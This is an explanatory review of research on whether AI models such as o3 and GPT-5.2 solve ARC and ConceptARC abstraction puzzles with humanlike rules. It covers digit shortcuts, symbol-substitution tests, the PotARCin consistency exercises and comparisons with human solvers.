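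A match between the stated rule and the grid does not prove that the model used that rule. The model wrote both after reasoning that outsiders could not see, so it could have produced the grid one way and described a different way. The raters must also have made allowances for misread images, since they counted 97% of o3's image answers as matches even though many of the answers that gave the intended rule had wrong grids.

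Other research gives reasons for doubt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes an experiment from the laboratory of Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University. Replacing a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. Mitchell told the magazine that the text a model generates while reasoning "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside it. That research concerns chains of thought, but the same problem could affect the short rules that models give with their answers. In *PotARCin*, Mitchell's group found that newer models often contradict a rule in other exercises even after writing it correctly as a program.

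o3's accuracy varied a great deal with the kind of rule it stated. That would be surprising if o3 had made up the rules afterwards, with no connection to its answers. A stronger test would give the model new inputs for which its stated rule and the intended rule produce different grids, and check which rule its output matches.

### Whether the comparison was fair

People saw colours, so they could not use shortcuts based on the digits. If they had seen digits, they might have used some of the same shortcuts as the models. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had taken high scores on these same digits as proof of humanlike abstraction, and that they are disputing that inference. This is a good defence of their claim about scores, but it does not show how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

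When o3 produced the correct grid from an image, the rule it gave was unintended or incorrect 30% of the time, about the same as when it was given digits. However, o3 may have used Python to turn the image into numbers, and if it misreads an image, it can give a rule that looks like a shortcut.

The models may also have seen the puzzles in training. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, and *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can rule this out for recent models. Familiarity would most likely raise the models' accuracy and might give them right answers without the right rules.

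Mondorf and colleagues, whose team includes Beger and Yi, made 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test inputs, on the same 16 concepts. They tested models whose internal workings are open to researchers. The best one, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. This suggests that the models often lacked a rule they could apply reliably, though slips in writing out the grids could also have caused some of the failures.

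But Mondorf and colleagues also found evidence of abstraction inside the models. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, had similar internal representations even when their rules and scenes were very different. The researchers conclude that models form stable abstractions of these operations. The representations were organised much less by ConceptARC's own concepts, such as inside and outside, so a model might represent movement in general but not containment. The study did not include o3.

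The rule study also covers only models from 2025, as Beger and colleagues admit, and models have since become far more accurate on ARC. A preliminary experiment in the same paper replaced the digits with other symbols, and its results suggest that the later GPT-5.2 still depended partly on the usual digits. Nobody has repeated the full classification of rules on the leading models of late 2026.

### Unhumanlike but general strategies

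A different objection is that a rule can be unhumanlike and still be a good one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers are too quick to treat a strategy that differs from ours as a lack of competence, a mistake they call "mechanistic chauvinism". They care about how general and flexible the strategy is. A model that learns a general method of addition can add, even if people do not use that method. A model that has memorised a huge table of sums cannot, because it will fail on any sum that is not in the table.

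By that standard, the category of unintended rules mixes good methods with bad ones. The rule about the largest digit is bad because it fails if the arbitrary colour code changes. But Gemini solved a puzzle about inside and outside by checking whether a cell was next to a black area that connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a stand-in for containment. Calling it a shortcut seems harsh, because it is also close to a general definition. A point is outside a closed outline if a path can run from it to the edge without crossing the outline.

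Still, when o3 gave an unintended rule, its grid was correct only 55% of the time, so as a group these rules were not general methods that merely looked strange. Beger and colleagues accept that unhumanlike reasoning can be useful, such as for finding new patterns in protein sequences, but they argue that models need human abstractions to generalise as people do and to explain themselves in terms people understand. A model could be competent in Millière and Rathkopf's sense and still not meet that standard.

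Millière and Rathkopf also warn against the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that an ability is missing because a task was failed. Piaget may have made this mistake about babies who didn't search for hidden toys. Beger and colleagues avoided it in the image tasks by looking at the rules as well as the grids.

### Whether the reasons matter

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, doubts that asking how models reach their answers is the best use of anyone's time. He told Quanta Magazine that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than to qualify each success by explaining how the model achieved it. OpenAI wants models that solve important problems and speed up science. Bubeck also called some earlier critical results "wrong", referring to a study by Apple researchers of how reasoning models fail on harder puzzles, not to the ConceptARC study. He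 thinks Apple's results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete.

Mitchell partly agrees. She pointed out that AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, is valuable although nobody knows exactly what associations it relies on. But she wants "the right answer for the right reason" so that people can trust a model, including in areas where they cannot easily check its answers.

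Bubeck's argument works best for something like a mathematical proof, which is useful in itself and which others can verify. The answer to an ARC puzzle is also easy to verify, but it isn't useful in itself. An ARC score is useful mainly for predicting how well a model will do on other problems, and a model that relies on the largest digit will probably do worse on those than one that understands the concepts of above and below.

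## Tests with altered puzzles, and studies of human solvers

If a model relies on the digits that stand for colours, changing the digits should lower its score. Researchers who study babies and animals often run experiments like this. They think of another method the subject could have used to succeed, then change the task so that method no longer works. Mitchell wants AI researchers to do the same, and her group has tried it on ARC.

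### Ruling out other explanations

Mitchell's best-known example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if he could not see the questioner's face or if the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was picking up tiny changes in the questioner's expression that showed when to stop tapping.

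Such controls can have flaws too. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a puppet struggle up a hill while another puppet either pushed it up or pushed it down, and nearly all of them reached for the helper. Another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the other scenes, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first team replied that the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a much larger trial across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. The same dispute can arise with AI. A model may do worse on an altered puzzle because it can no longer use a shortcut, or because the change made the puzzle harder in some unrelated way.

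Mitchell drew six principles from this research for a keynote at NeurIPS in December 2025, and published them in *AI Magazine* in 2026. She asks researchers to watch for their tendency to see human qualities in machines, to doubt every hypothesis (including their own) and run controls, to vary the test items, to ask how a system gets its answers, to separate performance from competence, and to study failures and welcome negative results.

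### Letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets

Mitchell's group had used altered tests before o3 existed. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several analogy tests, including letter strings like the ones Copycat solved. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then invented alphabets in which some letters had swapped places or symbols had replaced the letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new alphabets force a solver to count positions in a list, and that the models could make the analogy but had trouble counting. They reported that GPT-4 could solve the problems when it was allowed to write and run code.

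Claire Stevenson, Mitchell and two colleagues (2026) similarly compared language models with children and adults in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* Children and adults who could solve letter-string analogies in the ordinary alphabet could also solve them with Greek letters and symbols, but the models did worse on these versions. The study first appeared in 2024, before OpenAI announced o3, so it is a precedent for testing o3 this way but not evidence about o3.

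### Symbols in place of digits

Beger and colleagues ran the ARC version of this test on GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. They replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark, for example, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. The model attempted the public evaluation puzzles of ARC and ARC-AGI-2 twice with digits and twice with symbols.

| GPT-5.2, medium effort | Digits | Symbols |
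|---|---|---|
| ARC, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

The drop of about 14 points on ARC is too large to be due to chance with 400 puzzles. The ARC-AGI-2 results also show a drop, but they are less certain because that set has only 120 puzzles.

Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC puzzles has overfitted the model to the usual digits, and that the model may also be using numerical shortcuts like the ones they found in o3's rules. This fits with ARC Prize's finding that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being told it. But there are other possible explanations. Language models are trained on huge numbers of tables and matrices made of digits and very few made of punctuation, so digits could be easier even for a model that had never been trained on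 ARC. Symbols such as the hash sign and the slash also have meanings in computer code that the model would have to ignore. A row of symbols may also break into less regular tokens than a row of digits, which would make it harder to keep track of columns.

Shuffling the digits would help to separate these explanations. If 3 stood for magenta and 6 for green, the grids would look as familiar as text, but they would no longer use ARC's own colour code. A large drop in accuracy would then suggest that the model had learned that code. If accuracy stayed about the same, the trouble with symbols would more likely come from the symbols themselves. Ideally, 0 would still stand for black, because it commonly means "empty" in many kinds of data. Shuffling would not remove every numerical shortcut, though, because a model could still find a rule based on the size of the digits that happened to fit the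 demonstrations.

GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its accuracy on ARC when the puzzles used symbols it had probably never seen in an ARC puzzle instead of digits. It would have lost far more if its ability depended mainly on the digits.

Beger and colleagues did not run this test on o3. The usual format may have helped o3-preview too, but the GPT-5.2 result cannot show by how much.

### Five uses of the same rule

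A model that has understood a puzzle's rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. *PotARCin* tests this with five further exercises on each of the 400 public training puzzles. The model has to:

- write a Python program that carries out the rule, which must work on hundreds of new examples;
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule, with all five judgments correct;
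- make up a new pair that follows the rule;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output grid to an input that could have produced it.

The name combines ARC with "Potemkin understanding", Marina Mancoridis and colleagues' term for passing a test without the understanding that a pass would indicate in a person. Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested five models from 2026, mostly at low reasoning effort. They also gave the models P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand.

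| | Output grid, ARC | All five exercises, ARC | Output grid, P-ARC | All five exercises, P-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

The models' ranking depends on the measure. Kimi produced the fewest correct grids on the ARC puzzles but did about as well as Claude on the five exercises combined.

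The size of the drop is less informative, because passing five exercises is harder than passing one. A model with an independent 87% chance of passing each exercise would pass all five only about half the time. Gemini scored between 76% and 88% on the separate exercises, not far below its 89% on output grids. All the models passed all five more often than their separate scores would predict if successes were independent.

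Beger, Yi and Mitchell put more weight on inconsistency. In some cases, a model wrote a program that got the puzzle's original examples right but then made a mistake on one of three other exercises. On the ARC puzzles, these wrong answers agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time. But low agreement is almost guaranteed, since a wrong answer will usually conflict with a correct program. It seems more useful to ask how often models with a correct program made such mistakes. Pooled over the five models, the published counts show mistakes in 7% of their judgments about single pairs, 16% of the new pairs they made up and 10% of the inputs they worked out from outputs. A person who could program the rule would probably make fewer mistakes, but the models applied it correctly most of the time.

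Some of the failures were ordinary unreliability. GPT-5.4 passed all five exercises on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. The team also took 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything and tested it again ten times with fresh examples. It failed at least once on 15 of them. On these puzzles, varying the exercise exposed only slightly more failures than repeating it. Five different exercises exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one exercise given five times. Without the exercise of making up new pairs, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%.

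The P-ARC results are harder to explain away. GPT-5.4's accuracy on ordinary output grids fell from 84% to 31% when the puzzles were new. Much of that drop could be due to familiarity with the public training puzzles, or to difficulty, since the team judges P-ARC to be harder than ARC.

Neither set has a proper human comparison. For P-ARC, two or three team members usually tried each new puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one produced the right output grid. Nobody has measured how many people would pass all five exercises, and most people would fail the programming one even if they understood the rule. *PotARCin* also did not test o3 or the leading models of late 2026. It shows that a model can score high on ARC and still apply a puzzle's rule unreliably, but it does not show that people would be more reliable.

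### How well people solve ARC puzzles

People are far from perfect on the ordinary puzzles too. For *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues tested 1,729 people recruited online on all 800 public ARC puzzles. Most participants saw five puzzles, and about ten to twelve people tried each one. They had up to three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt only whether it was right. *Scientific Data* published the dataset in 2025.

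| Puzzles solved | Training puzzles | Public evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| With one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Within two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Within three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| By at least one participant | 98.8% | 98.8% |

An earlier study put human accuracy at 83.8% on 40 of the training puzzles. The fair comparison is with the new study's 76.2% on training puzzles, though people often use its 64.2% on evaluation puzzles instead. The 64.2% is uncertain, because about a quarter of the people given evaluation puzzles dropped out before finishing. Counting their missing puzzles as failures would lower it to 55.9%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 68.9%.

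On the same 400 evaluation puzzles, o3-preview scored 82.8% with six samples, well above the average participant. At least one participant solved 98.8% of the puzzles, but that figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of about ten people got it right in any of three tries. A comparable figure for o3-preview would count a puzzle as solved if any of its samples was right, even if that answer lost the vote among samples.

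LeGris and colleagues describe the average as what a paid internet worker will typically do at the given rate of pay, and warn against reading it as a limit on human ability. A third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, also found that circumstances affected performance. They gave 75 of the training puzzles to 40 people supervised by an experimenter over video call and to 220 people working online. The supervised group solved about 90% and the online group about 80%, even though the researchers had excluded online participants who solved ten puzzles or fewer.

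Ahn and colleagues did not test any AI models, but one of their results bears on Mitchell's assumption that a solver should need little practice. People did well from the start. Over the session, they started their answers sooner but became slightly less accurate. They seemed to get used to the format without getting better at finding rules, though tiredness could have hidden some learning, since a session could last two hours.

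### What people do while solving

*H-ARC* includes about 586,000 recorded actions, such as colouring a cell, copying the input or changing the size of the grid. In a third of cases, people began by setting the size of the output. On the evaluation puzzles, a second attempt raised accuracy from 47.8% to 60.2%, so people fixed roughly a quarter of their first mistakes once they knew they were wrong.

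LeGris and colleagues compared this with two systems from 2024, one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other using Greenblatt's program-writing method with GPT-4o. A second attempt raised the systems' scores by only 1.4 and 3.5 points, respectively. The comparison favours people, though, because the GPT-4o system chose its answers in advance by a vote among its programs and was not told that its first answer was wrong. Results from these systems are also weak evidence about a reasoning model such as o3.

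Participants wrote down their rule after the first attempt, before they knew whether it was right. Beger and colleagues report that the 2025 version of the study used a simple statistical program to predict which puzzle each description belonged to, and found that people described the puzzles in terms of objects, geometry and number. That agrees with the rules people gave for ConceptARC puzzles and supports Chollet's choice of core knowledge as the basis for the puzzles.

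Another dataset, *ARCTraj* (2025), records people's solutions to the 400 training puzzles as actions on whole objects instead of single cells. The paper says this better reflects how people group what they see. The dataset is convenient for studying strategy, but it cannot be independent evidence that people think in objects, because its recording format is built on that assumption.

### Human and model errors

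Errors can reveal more than correct answers, since many different rules can lead to the right grid. In *H-ARC*, the wrong grids of people and of the two 2024 systems were about equally far from the correct answer, with 19% of cells different on average. But a human error and a machine error on the same puzzle differed in 25% of cells, which LeGris and colleagues interpret as a sign that people and the systems make different kinds of mistakes. To support that conclusion, they would also need to report how much two people's errors on the same puzzle differ, which they do not. People were also more likely than the systems to submit a copy of one of the grids on the screen, and these copies made up nearly a tenth of human errors.

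LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues later came to a more mixed conclusion in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026). They tried to reconstruct the rule behind each wrong answer. They started with a short program for the correct rule, had a language model change a few lines, and kept the new program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that a person or model had submitted. In one puzzle, the solver had to pick the least common object. A program that picked the rightmost object instead reproduced a common human mistake. That rule fit the first two demonstrations but not the third.

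The method reproduced about half of the errors it was tried on, for both people and models. Both tended to use rules that were too simple, explained only some of the demonstrations, or linked the wrong features of a puzzle. Models that reasoned for longer showed these tendencies to a different extent, so some of the similarity between people and models may reflect limited effort by both. The models tested were open-weight reasoning models and did not include o3.

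The resemblance has limits, since a program can reproduce an answer without matching how the solver reached it. The search also starts from the correct rule, so it finds mistakes close to that rule and misses stranger ones, where people and machines might differ most.

Fewer than 2% of the human errors that the method reproduced came from a rule that fit every demonstration, whereas o3 stated such a rule for about half of its wrong grids on ConceptARC. People may often fail because they settle on a rule without checking it against all the demonstrations, while o3 may check more carefully but accept rules that a person would not think of. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies used different puzzles and different ways of finding the rule. Researchers could test it by applying the same method to o3-preview's wrong answers on the public puzzles, some of which Bober-Irizar has already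 examined.

### Effort and brain activity

People and models also seem to spend effort differently. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared the time people took in *H-ARC* with the length of the reasoning that six open models wrote, including DeepSeek-R1 and two models from OpenAI. The models tended to write longer reasoning on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were weak, at 0.16 to 0.30 for the five models with enough data. On any given puzzle, people who succeeded had spent about 27% longer than people who failed, whereas the models' reasoning was longer in failed attempts.

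Wang suggests that people give up when they do not expect to get further, while models keep going. Some of the human failures look like giving up, because the quickest quarter involved a median of only 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest. But participants received most of their pay whether or not they solved anything, so these quick failures may reflect motivation more than how people reason. Each model made only one attempt per puzzle, so the result compares models that solved a puzzle with other models that did not, and weaker models may write more.

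Pinier, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, recorded people's brain activity and eye movements during visual analogy problems and compared the recordings with the internal representations of language models. They report some alignment between the two. Such alignment could show that a model groups problems in a similar way to people, but it would not prove that the model uses the same concepts. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for o3 because OpenAI has not released its weights.
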